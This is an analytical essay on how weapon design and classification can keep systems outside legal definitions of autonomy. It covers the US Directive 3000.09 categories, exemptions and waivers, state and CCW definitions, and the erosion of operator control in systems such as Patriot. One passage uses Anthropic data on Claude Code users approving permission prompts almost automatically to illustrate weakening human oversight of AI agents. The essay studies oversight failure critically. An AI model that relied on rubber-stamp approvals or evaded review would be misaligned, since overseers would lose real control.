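# How System Design Can Evade Legal Definitions of Autonomy

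## What a definition of autonomy does, and what it means to game one

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that can select and attack a target without further help once a person has switched it on. Governments, armed forces and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about what rules such weapons need. Any rule has to define which weapons it covers, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that these groups have not agreed on a definition. The wording matters because people can often describe the same weapon in two ways, only one of which brings it under the rule.

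The Altius, a drone from the American defence company Anduril, for example, can recognise and track targets and carry out an entire mission by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still decides whether to attack or abort once the drone has found a possible target. One could accurately call the Altius either an autonomous weapon that needs a person's approval to attack or a human-controlled weapon with unusually good software.

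In the United States, the approvals a weapon needs depend partly on whether the Pentagon classifies it as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into one of a few exempt categories. A semi-autonomous weapon, meaning one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, needs neither approval, though it still goes through testing and legal review like any other weapon.

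People who know the policy well disagree about how heavy the extra burden is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, describes a simple checklist of requirements that every weapon should meet anyway in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. If that is right, a developer gains little by escaping the label. But Horowitz also complains that fear of bureaucratic constraints is holding back autonomy inside the department, and a developer who fears a review has a reason to avoid it even if the fear is unjustified.

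### The kill chain and the loop

Militaries call the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result the kill chain. A drone hunting tanks might sweep an area with sensors while its software detects an object, classifies it as a tank and tracks it. A person or the software then selects that tank for attack, the drone strikes, and someone checks the damage. Software can do many of these steps without making the weapon autonomous under the US definition. Gubrud (2015), a critic of the US policy, pointed out that a semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one except target selection, including the ability to seek, detect, identify and prioritise targets, and to fire. The classification therefore depends on what a person does at a single step, which could be ten minutes of studying imagery or one tap on a screen.

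The person's role is usually described with phrases about a "loop" of decision-making. The definitions below follow Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). The last column gives the nearest American category.

| Phrase | The operator's part | If the operator does nothing | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Gives the command to attack | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
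| Human on the loop | Watches and can override | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | None | The attack goes ahead and nobody can stop it | Autonomous |

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can work in either of the first two ways. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). If the operator is too distracted or overloaded to respond, the system therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode.

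Writers use these phrases inconsistently. Human Rights Watch observed in its *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons with a human supervisor. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, reserves "autonomy" for systems in which nobody can intervene, and calls a loosely supervised system "near-autonomous". Human Rights Watch, by contrast, counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too thin to make a difference. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but warned that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". People were thus already worried about empty approvals in 2012, when the US issued its first directive and definitions.

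Horowitz would drop the loop phrases altogether, arguing that they imply a continuous human oversight that even conventional weapons lack. Suppose a commander authorises an attack and a pilot launches a missile that cannot be recalled. The missile later turns on its seeker, looks for an enemy aircraft and destroys it. A human was clearly in the loop when the attack began but not when the missile picked its target. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the missile had a human in the loop simply because they meant different loops. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the US directive, although senior officers have at times spoken as if it were a requirement.

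### Capability, mode and use

"Autonomous" is similarly ambiguous, because it can describe what a weapon can do, the setting it is running in, or how its owner uses it.

Capability is what the machine could do if someone let it. Just Security notes that the Harpy, an Israeli drone that could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, was arguably an autonomous weapon by that standard. A mode is a setting the operator chooses. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, is normally under direct human control, but when more missiles arrive than a person can follow, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could. Use covers what a military intends a weapon for and what its crews do with it. If the reports are right, the Altius is autonomous by capability but semi-autonomous by use.

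The US directive draws on all three. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The exemption from senior review depends on whether the weapon has any "modes of operation" in which it is meant to function autonomously.

None of these works well as the only test. A capability test catches weapons that navies have relied on for decades, and it treats a closely supervised drone the same as an unsupervised one. A use test takes supervision into account but depends on a promise about future conduct. A 2021 United Nations report on the war in Libya described Kargu-2 drones engaging convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, which led some analysts to call the weapon fully autonomous. STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, disputes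 that and maintains that a human operator carries out the strikes. The drone's design does not settle the dispute, because the answer depends on how someone set it up on a particular day.

Gubrud objects to relying on use because a weapon that needs only a human "Go" is one small modification away from not needing it. Gubrud would instead treat a weapon as autonomous if it completes an engagement without further human intervention, whatever its owner intended. This is easier to apply than a test of intention, but it would relabel many homing missiles already in service as autonomous. Gubrud accepts this and would deal with it by listing exceptions.

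The way people use a system can also change while its capability stays the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. Most turns were short, but the longest (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, whereas improvements in capability alone would have produced jumps. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Under a rule that depends on use, such a system can cross the legal threshold without any change to its design.

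### Three ways to end up outside the definition

Gaming a definition of autonomy means keeping a system outside the definition while the machine still makes the choice that the rule was meant to reserve for a person. The term refers to this result, whether or not anyone intended it. Someone may have planned it or interpreted unclear wording in the way that suited them, or human control may have weakened as the system was used.

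A developer might deliberately add an approval step solely to avoid a review. The best evidence of this would be internal requirements documents, emails and contract drafts showing who asked for the step and why. US policy creates one such record by calling for officials to document the determination that a weapon falls into an exempt category, before formal development and again before fielding. The design itself can also be evidence, for instance if the screen gives the operator no information that could justify a refusal.

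A motive to evade a definition of autonomy is alone weak evidence that someone has done so. The people Horowitz complains about feared review, and they responded by holding back from autonomy rather than disguising it. Commercial incentives can even push companies towards a label that implies more autonomy. Anduril marketed the Altius as having an operator *on* the loop, though operators in the field are reportedly *in* it.

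A weapon's owner can game a definition by putting an ambiguous weapon in the category with fewer obligations. Gubrud's example is the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. Based on a promotional video from its maker, Lockheed Martin, Gubrud described a missile that could steer around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, pick one ship from among several and plan its final approach, all without contact with any human decision-maker. In 2013 Gubrud asked officials whether this was an autonomous weapon and got no answer. A *New York Times* reporter later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous, which meant it did not need senior review.

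There is a reasonable case for that classification. Paul Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 directive, argued with Horowitz that the test is whether a human has decided on the target, and they pointed out that torpedoes already homed in on propeller noise in the Second World War. There is no sign in the story that anyone designed the missile to fit the definition. An outsider trying to tell whether the reading is fair or just convenient would want the written reasons for it and evidence that it is also applied to similar weapons, including a rival's. It would also help to know what the missile would have to do to count as autonomous, which Gubrud could not establish.

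Limits on automatic operation can erode in use. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance not to use its automatic mode, which was carried over from an older system for intercepting nuclear missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for step-by-step human control, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army came out of the war confident in that mode. In 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18.

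The second loss is more instructive because commanders had already tried to restore human review. After the Tornado loss, they kept launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Nobody was evading a rule about autonomy, since the first US directive on it was still nine years away. Hawley blames naive trust in the system, poor preparation of crews, and an automatic mode that gave operators few chances to influence it.

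ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The Patriot missile system only partly supports this claim. Its design limited what a supervisor could do, but the reliance on automatic mode developed years after the system was fielded.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, found a similar drift across 28 air defence systems. Operators had moved from active control to passive supervision and were "unintentionally" set up to fail. The paper's most detailed case studies are of systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft, so they are better evidence of how control fails than of how often it fails.

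Detecting erosion requires measurements over time, and the clearest ones come from civilian software. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the journalist Schneider describes pressing "approve" again and again, then looking up how to turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore also tested 1,053 paid testers by replacing one ordinary prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

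Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual, though that alone would not explain the fall within a session. An armed force could run the same kind of test by adding false targets to exercises and recording how often operators refuse them, both when a system is first fielded and every year afterwards.

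Simply counting approvals can mislead in both directions. Claude Code users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which looks like real judgment. In Anthropic's earlier study, experienced users let the agent run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had apparently replaced one form of oversight with another.

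A rule that makes autonomous weapons harder to field is meant partly to change designs, so a developer who responds by adding real human control has complied with it, even if the only motive was to skip a review. Under a reasonable standard from Bode and Watts, control is real when the operator understands how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, knows enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choice as well as abort the attack. An Altius operator who meets that standard is exercising the kind of control the rule is meant to encourage.

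A weapon system that falls short of real human control can still stay outside a legal definition of autonomy in five ways. Its designers can require only nominal human approval, let the operator define targets so broadly that the machine makes the actual selection, include modes that an operator can switch, provide a veto that nobody can use in time, or move the decision into software that does not count as a weapon.

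## How the US directive sorts weapons

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews of it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion piece from the week of the deadline in early September, treated the update as still to come, and no new text was public by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a 30 November memo about the military's planned drone headquarters, and the milestones in that story do not include a new directive. The department may have finished an update without releasing it, though it published both earlier versions. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest public version.

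Trump's memorandum gives little guidance on definitions. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hasty rewrite of the directive. He asked what the department would do if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment over force. The department could have much the same effect by leaving the review process unchanged and redrawing the categories that decide which weapons go through it.

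### The wording of the categories

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous one by what it is "intended to" do, so a drone such as the Altius can meet both definitions. The review rules mostly go by intended use, but a semi-autonomous weapon loses its exemption from review if its owner intends any of its "modes of operation" to be autonomous. A drone with an autonomous setting that crews are meant to use in emergencies should therefore go to review, even if emergencies are rare.

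Under the semi-autonomous definition, targets must be "selected by an operator", and software can handle almost every other step before the strike, including choosing when to fire. The operator must keep control of that selection, but the definition sets no minimum for how long the operator must spend on it or how much they must know.

Other parts of the directive address the quality of the operator's decision. For example, controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and give clear feedback on what the system is doing, so that operators can make informed choices. These requirements set standards for a weapon's design but do not affect its category. A semi-autonomous weapon whose screen showed the operator almost nothing would breach the directive and still count as semi-autonomous.

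An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count as a group. The directive does not limit how many targets a group can contain, how far apart they can be or how long ago the operator chose them. Just Security has urged the Pentagon to use the update to clarify how tightly bounded a group must be.

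In a separate clause, the directive classifies homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The missile cannot identify which ship the operator selected. The label therefore fits well when a crew fires the missile at a lone warship in open ocean, but badly when the crew fires the same missile into a busy strait. The directive gives no figure for how high the probability must be.

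### From proposal to approval

Before anyone can ask which category a weapon belongs to, the weapon has to fall under the directive. Seven kinds of system do not:

- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Some of these weapons are excluded because they have little to do with autonomy. An unguided bomb, for example, doesn't select targets. The exclusion of cyber tools is harder to explain this way, as is that of mines, which go off without anyone choosing the victim. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an official said of the cyber exclusion only that it dated from 2012 and that other policies apply.

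The last item on the list depends on the meaning of "weapon system", which the directive takes from the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published while the update was pending, argues that the department still reads the definition as meaning a drone or missile, and that the update should also cover the software that chooses targets and directs the drones.

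For a weapon that is covered, the directive provides a flow chart. It comes to five questions.

| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or does the department intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? | No senior review | Go to step 2 |
| 2 | Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel (equipment rather than people) to defend bases or crewed platforms against very fast or very large attacks? | No senior review | Go to step 3 |
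| 3 | Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels? | No senior review | Go to step 4 |
| 4 | Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, as a jammer does? | No senior review | Senior review, then step 5 |
| 5 | Do the senior officials approve it? | Develop or field it | Do not develop or field it |

A programme that gets a yes at any of the first four steps avoids senior review and continues under the ordinary rules for buying weapons. For example, if an operator picks out every tank that a tank-hunting drone attacks, the answer at step 1 is yes. If the operator instead tells the drone to attack any tank of a certain model inside a box on the map, the drone goes to senior review, because a model of tank is a type of target and so cannot be a specific target group, and the drone is also used offensively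 and has a lethal warhead.

The third version has a switch that lets the crew choose between those two ways of working, and the chart and the policy text treat it differently. The text requires approval for weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation". The chart doesn't mention modes, only whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous, so a programme office that has promised never to flip the switch could answer yes at step 1 in good faith. The text should take precedence, because it is the actual policy and the directive describes the chart as something that "can help determine" the answer. However, a busy official is likely to consult the chart.

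The first of the two senior reviews comes before formal development, which in a smaller programme begins once the preliminary design review is complete. Engineers can therefore do a good deal of early research without senior approval. The second comes before fielding, the point at which troops can use the weapon in operations and not just in tests and exercises. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first and its acquisition chief for the second.

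At the first review, officials look mainly at designs and plans. They check, for example, that the design lets people exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. This US standard does not require a person to approve each strike. By the second review, officials expect results, including tests under realistic conditions and a demonstration that trained operators can use the weapon lawfully.

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if the developer changes its algorithms, target set or intended environment so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. Commanders in the field may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption unless they get specific approval first. This rule bars crews from turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without approval by changing how they use it, but the directive does not explain how anyone would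 find out if they did.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

When the Pentagon released the current version, Horowitz told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Outside experts largely agreed. The document grew from 15 pages to 24, but according to Breaking Defense, they thought the flow chart and a new working group would help programmes, and they found no major new limits on what the military could build. However, a comparison with the Department of Defense's 2012 text shows that several smaller edits did move the boundaries.

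The new definitions drop the word "human" from "human operator" and "human-supervised", which is probably the least important edit, though the most eye-catching. The operator must still be human, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Without that definition, software might qualify as the operator, and a weapon could then count as semi-autonomous even if one program selected the targets for another. Horowitz said the rewrite was meant to clarify the directive's language, which is consistent with cutting a redundant word.

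Others still use the old phrase. CSIS restores "human operator" in the definition it proposes for the update. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official maintained in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive allows a weapon to select and attack targets with no operator involved, provided the right officials have approved it. Only one line of the glossary now guarantees that an operator is a person, so that line is worth checking when the update appears.

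The directive's definition of "target selection" also changed in 2023. The 2012 version defined it as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", so selecting a target meant deciding to attack it. The current version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which is closer to what software does and can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, a program that picks out a tank for attack has selected it, even if a person then approves the attack. On a lenient reading, the program has only identified a *potential* target, as the directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to do, and the operator who confirmed the target selected it.

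The 2023 directive also dropped a requirement that engineers could test. The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if the radio link failed, the weapon would not choose and attack targets that no operator had selected. An inspector could check this by cutting the link. The 2023 version does require every weapon to break off or seek further instructions if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, which partly overlaps with the old requirement. But a drone that picks its own target within that time and area would satisfy this rule.

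The 2023 version of the directive widened the exemptions for defensive weapons. The earlier version exempted supervised autonomous weapons from senior review only when they defended occupied bases or crewed platforms against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It also barred these weapons from selecting humans as targets, and the current limit to materiel keeps roughly that restriction. The 2023 version allows the weapon to be located away from the base it protects, and adds an exemption for weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. The added exemption is surprisingly loose because it mentions neither local defence nor fast or massed attacks. A supervised weapon that escorts an uncrewed ship and destroys equipment it classifies as a threat could plausibly qualify.

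### What a programme gains from the semi-autonomous label

A programme whose weapon is classed as semi-autonomous avoids both senior reviews but little else, since the directive's rules on operator training, understandable controls and human judgment still apply.

Horowitz describes the senior review as a checklist that every weapon should meet anyway, and the directive's text largely supports this description. Almost everything the senior officials must verify is already required elsewhere in the directive for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The clearest exception is that, before development, they must confirm that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets.

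Under the directive, the main difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is who checks that they meet the requirements. The military service that wants a semi-autonomous weapon is largely responsible for meeting the requirements itself. An autonomous weapon also needs approval from officials outside the service, who can refuse it. The directive sets no deadline for their decision.

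Classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous also makes its software easier to update. The developer of an approved autonomous weapon has to consider with every major update whether the new algorithms or targets require another round of senior approval. A semi-autonomous weapon can receive equally large updates under the ordinary testing rules, as long as operators still select the targets. For a drone whose makers rewrite its software every few weeks in response to enemy jamming, avoiding repeat reviews may matter more than avoiding the original ones.

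The label is also fairly easy to claim. The service makes the initial decision about whether its weapon needs senior review. It should document that decision, but the directive does not require anyone outside the service to countersign it. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes lawyers, testers and policy officials, can advise on whether a review is needed, but only if a service or agency asks.

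How tempted people are to game the definition depends on what they think the directive does. Human Rights Watch, in its 2013 review, described the first version as in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, but criticised it for letting senior officials waive the restriction. If the directive were a moratorium, the label would determine whether a weapon could exist, and developers would have a strong reason to contest it. Horowitz and Scharre reply that the directive bans nothing. As Horowitz told reporters in 2023, it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It adds a review that a developer with a sound weapon can pass.

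Horowitz and Scharre are right about the text. Even an autonomous weapon that targets people can be approved, because the restrictions on human targets only remove the exemptions. A developer therefore has much less to gain by disguising a weapon than it would under a ban. But the developer also risks little by choosing the convenient label, since no outsider routinely checks it, so a modest incentive can be enough. Time pressure could strengthen that incentive. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to reach its first operating capability by October 2027, and even a short delay would matter to a programme trying to meet that date.

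Public evidence cannot show how often this happens. Just Security found no reports that the US military has deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, and no official statement that it has not. If few such weapons are in service, it might be because the military builds few of them, because the review stops them, or because programmes keep an operator's approval in the design to avoid the review.

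### The waiver and Congress

The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who conduct it. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. The 2023 version drops the 2012 version's ban on waiving the legal review. That change probably has little practical effect, because a separate part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, still requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

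Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers, though notification does not give Congress a veto. A programme that admits its weapon is autonomous and asks for a waiver will now come to the attention of Congress, whereas under the directive a programme that calls the same weapon semi-autonomous only has to leave a record in the department's own files.

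On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished work on a defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would write the directive's review process into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The directive is currently the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it.

The bill would also make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific, since it has never been clearly defined. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and have a fail-safe that returns them to manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. Those records could be especially useful against gaming, because an investigator could compare what the software proposed with what the operator changed. A separate repository would collect failures and near misses.

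The bill has two weaknesses as a remedy. If it codifies the existing review process, it will presumably also codify the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and the practice of letting services classify their own weapons. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, and Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House version directs the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves the details to the department.

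Neither version had become law when the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* recorded their progress. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A Senate motion to begin debate had failed on 14 July, when it received 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against. The dispute had little to do with autonomous weapons. Legis1 reports that Democrats refused to treat the bill as routine business while Trump continued a military conflict that Congress had not authorised. The majority leader kept open the option of another vote, but the Senate had not acted further as of 1 September.

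## How states and draft treaties define autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon. Governments seeking international rules have worked mostly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. They also brought very different definitions to the talks, and a weapon that is clearly autonomous under one definition can fall well outside another.

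Three weapons show how much the definitions differ. The first is a loitering munition that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar that switches on, as Israel's Harpy does. Its operator chooses the area and the kind of radar but not the individual radar. The second is a drone that homes in on one vehicle its operator has marked on a screen. The third is a ship's gun such as the Phalanx, running in automatic mode while the crew watches.

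### Seven definitions, three weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has one of the broadest definitions. It treats a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets without human intervention. The munition and the gun meet that test, but the drone doesn't, because a person chose the target vehicle. The machine's sophistication is irrelevant, so even a decades-old gun counts. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the legal scholar Sari (2026), similarly distinguishes between sending a weapon against a preselected target and sending it to find members of a category.

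The ICRC's definition can be wide because the ICRC does not want to ban everything it covers. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) backed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and asked for another on those that target people. The ICRC would allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The munition and the gun could both stay in service under those rules.

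In 2023, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed draft articles to the CCW with a test that closely follows the American directive. The test produces the same three results as the ICRC's. But the six countries' prohibitions largely restated existing law, such as a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians, so the broad definition placed few new restrictions on them.

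In a 2019 working paper, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon as "an unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. The munition is probably outside this definition because it is ordnance. The gun is probably outside it too, because a crew switches it on and supervises it.

France renounces fully autonomous weapons but permits partially autonomous ones under conditions. Its Defence Ethics Committee described fully autonomous weapons in 2021 as able to change their own operating rules beyond the limits their commanders set, and to decide to act without the command assessing the situation. Partially autonomous weapons may identify targets and open fire within a framework set by commanders. All three example weapons are partially autonomous at most.

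In a 2018 working paper, China listed five characteristics of an autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. In military doctrine from 2011 and 2017, the UK reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". None of the three weapons comes close to meeting either definition.

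The table applies each wording to the three weapons. The verdicts follow from the definitions and are not official government rulings. The CCW row uses the definition that its expert group adopted in September 2026.

| Definition | Radar-hunting munition | Drone homing on a marked vehicle | Ship's gun in automatic mode | What its backers attach to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes | No | Yes | Bans on some, limits on the rest |
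| US and five allies, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly existing law |
| CCW experts, 2026 | Yes | No | Probably | Nothing binding so far |
| Russia, 2019 | Probably not | No | Probably not | No new rules |
| France, 2021 (fully autonomous) | No | No | No | Renunciation |
| China, 2018 | No | No | No | A ban on use |
| UK, former doctrine | No | No | No | A promise not to build them |

The states that offered to give up all autonomous weapons had defined them so that none of the three qualified. The six countries behind the draft articles accepted a definition that covers weapons already in service, but attached few new obligations to it. Readers can therefore learn little about a government's position from its definition unless they also know what rule it would apply.

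### How a ban can end up covering nothing

A weapon must meet all five conditions on China's list to count as autonomous, so a developer who wants to avoid the definition needs to fail only one and will pick the easiest. Suppose a Harpy-like munition has no data link. It meets three of the five conditions because it is lethal, operates alone and cannot be called back. It falls outside the definition because it attacks only radars and does not learn. If a later version did learn and attacked anything that moved, its maker could still avoid the definition by adding an abort switch, even one that no operator could realistically use in time.

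The fourth condition causes a further problem because it limits the ban to weapons that strike without regard to who or what the target is. International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs armed conflict, already forbids such weapons, so the ban would cover either nothing or only what was already illegal. China wrote that the characteristics "include but are not limited to" these five. Those words would widen a list of examples, but in a list of requirements that must all be met, they could narrow the category even more.

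China's definition can be read more sympathetically in light of its 2022 proposal. There, China used the same five characteristics to describe *unacceptable* autonomous weapons and set a separate standard for acceptable ones, which must stay under human control and allow people to suspend them at any time. The munition without a data link would not meet the standard for acceptable weapons, but it would not count as unacceptable either. China's scheme does not clearly cover weapons that fall between the two categories, as real weapons are likely to do.

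The British definition instead set a single threshold so high that no existing weapon met it. Ministers could therefore promise not to build autonomous weapons without giving up any they had. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. Such a threshold can also become outdated. A machine that understood a commander's general intent seemed remote in 2011, but software agents now take a broad instruction and work out the steps themselves. A weapon built around such an agent might meet the old British definition, while the Harpy, which finds and attacks radars on its own, still would not.

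The UK has since moved away from that wording without replacing it. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the government rejected another Lords committee's request to adopt an official definition, though it had endorsed one in the draft articles in 2023.

A government may choose a narrow definition for reasons other than evasion. It may reasonably want to keep the guns that protect its sailors out of a ban, and a high threshold does that in one sentence. The ICRC also keeps these guns out of a ban, using a broad definition and graded rules. Its approach takes longer to negotiate, but it places some limits on the radar-hunting munition.

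### The definition of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted a definition by consensus after three years of drafting. It covers one or more weapons and pieces of technology "operating together". This combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The engagement must result in loss of life and take place without "intervention by a human being operating the system".

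The words "capable of" matter most to a developer trying to avoid the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained just before adoption that the group had agreed the definition does not depend on a system's intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them. A developer therefore cannot avoid the definition by citing what a system was designed to do, as the US directive partly allows. A drone with an autonomous setting would count even if its owners had promised never to use that setting.

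The chair also stated that "capable of" governs the manner of engagement, which matters for lethality. If a Phalanx is able to kill, for example by hitting a crewed aircraft, it should meet the definition whatever its crew normally shoots at. This applies even though a navy could argue that shooting down missiles does not result in loss of life, since nobody is aiming the gun at people.

A weapon can still fall outside the definition if a person chooses the target. The earlier draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provided that an operator setting the parameters of the target does not by itself exclude a weapon from the definition. The final version keeps that idea and adds a sentence about a "specific group of targets". The chair explained the phrase as a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation.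 If they choose only a class of targets and the machine finds the members, the weapon still meets the definition. This distinction is very close to the American one between a specific target group and a type of target, and it leaves the same uncertainty about how large or spread out a group can be.

Drafters also reworded the requirement for how a weapon's parts must be connected, replacing the December draft's "functionally integrated combination" with "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari argues that the new phrase is looser. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery fell outside the old wording, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a sensor could be part of an autonomous weapon on a day when it sends data to one, and not the next. The chair maintained that the meaning was the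 same and that the new phrase only avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

No delegation objected to the chair's understandings when he invited comments. But the understandings are a chair's statement and not part of the definition, so a state can later argue for another reading. Türkiye stated for the record the same evening that it regards the definition as merely descriptive and open to later revision.

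A July 2024 draft excluded remote-controlled munitions, mines and unexploded ordnance, much as the US directive does. The British advocacy group Article 36 (2024) replied that mines do meet the definition. By December 2025 the draft no longer included this list, but it still allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

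In a 2013 critique of British policy, Article 36 also gave the debate its best-known phrase when it called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group chose the word "meaningful" to address nominal approval. It later explained that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control. In 2016 its co-founder Richard Moyes and the researcher Heather Roff listed what such control requires: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance for timely human judgement and intervention, and someone to hold accountable.

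In a 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control to be meaningful. Under "tracking", a system's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under "tracing", the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and recognises their own responsibility for that outcome.

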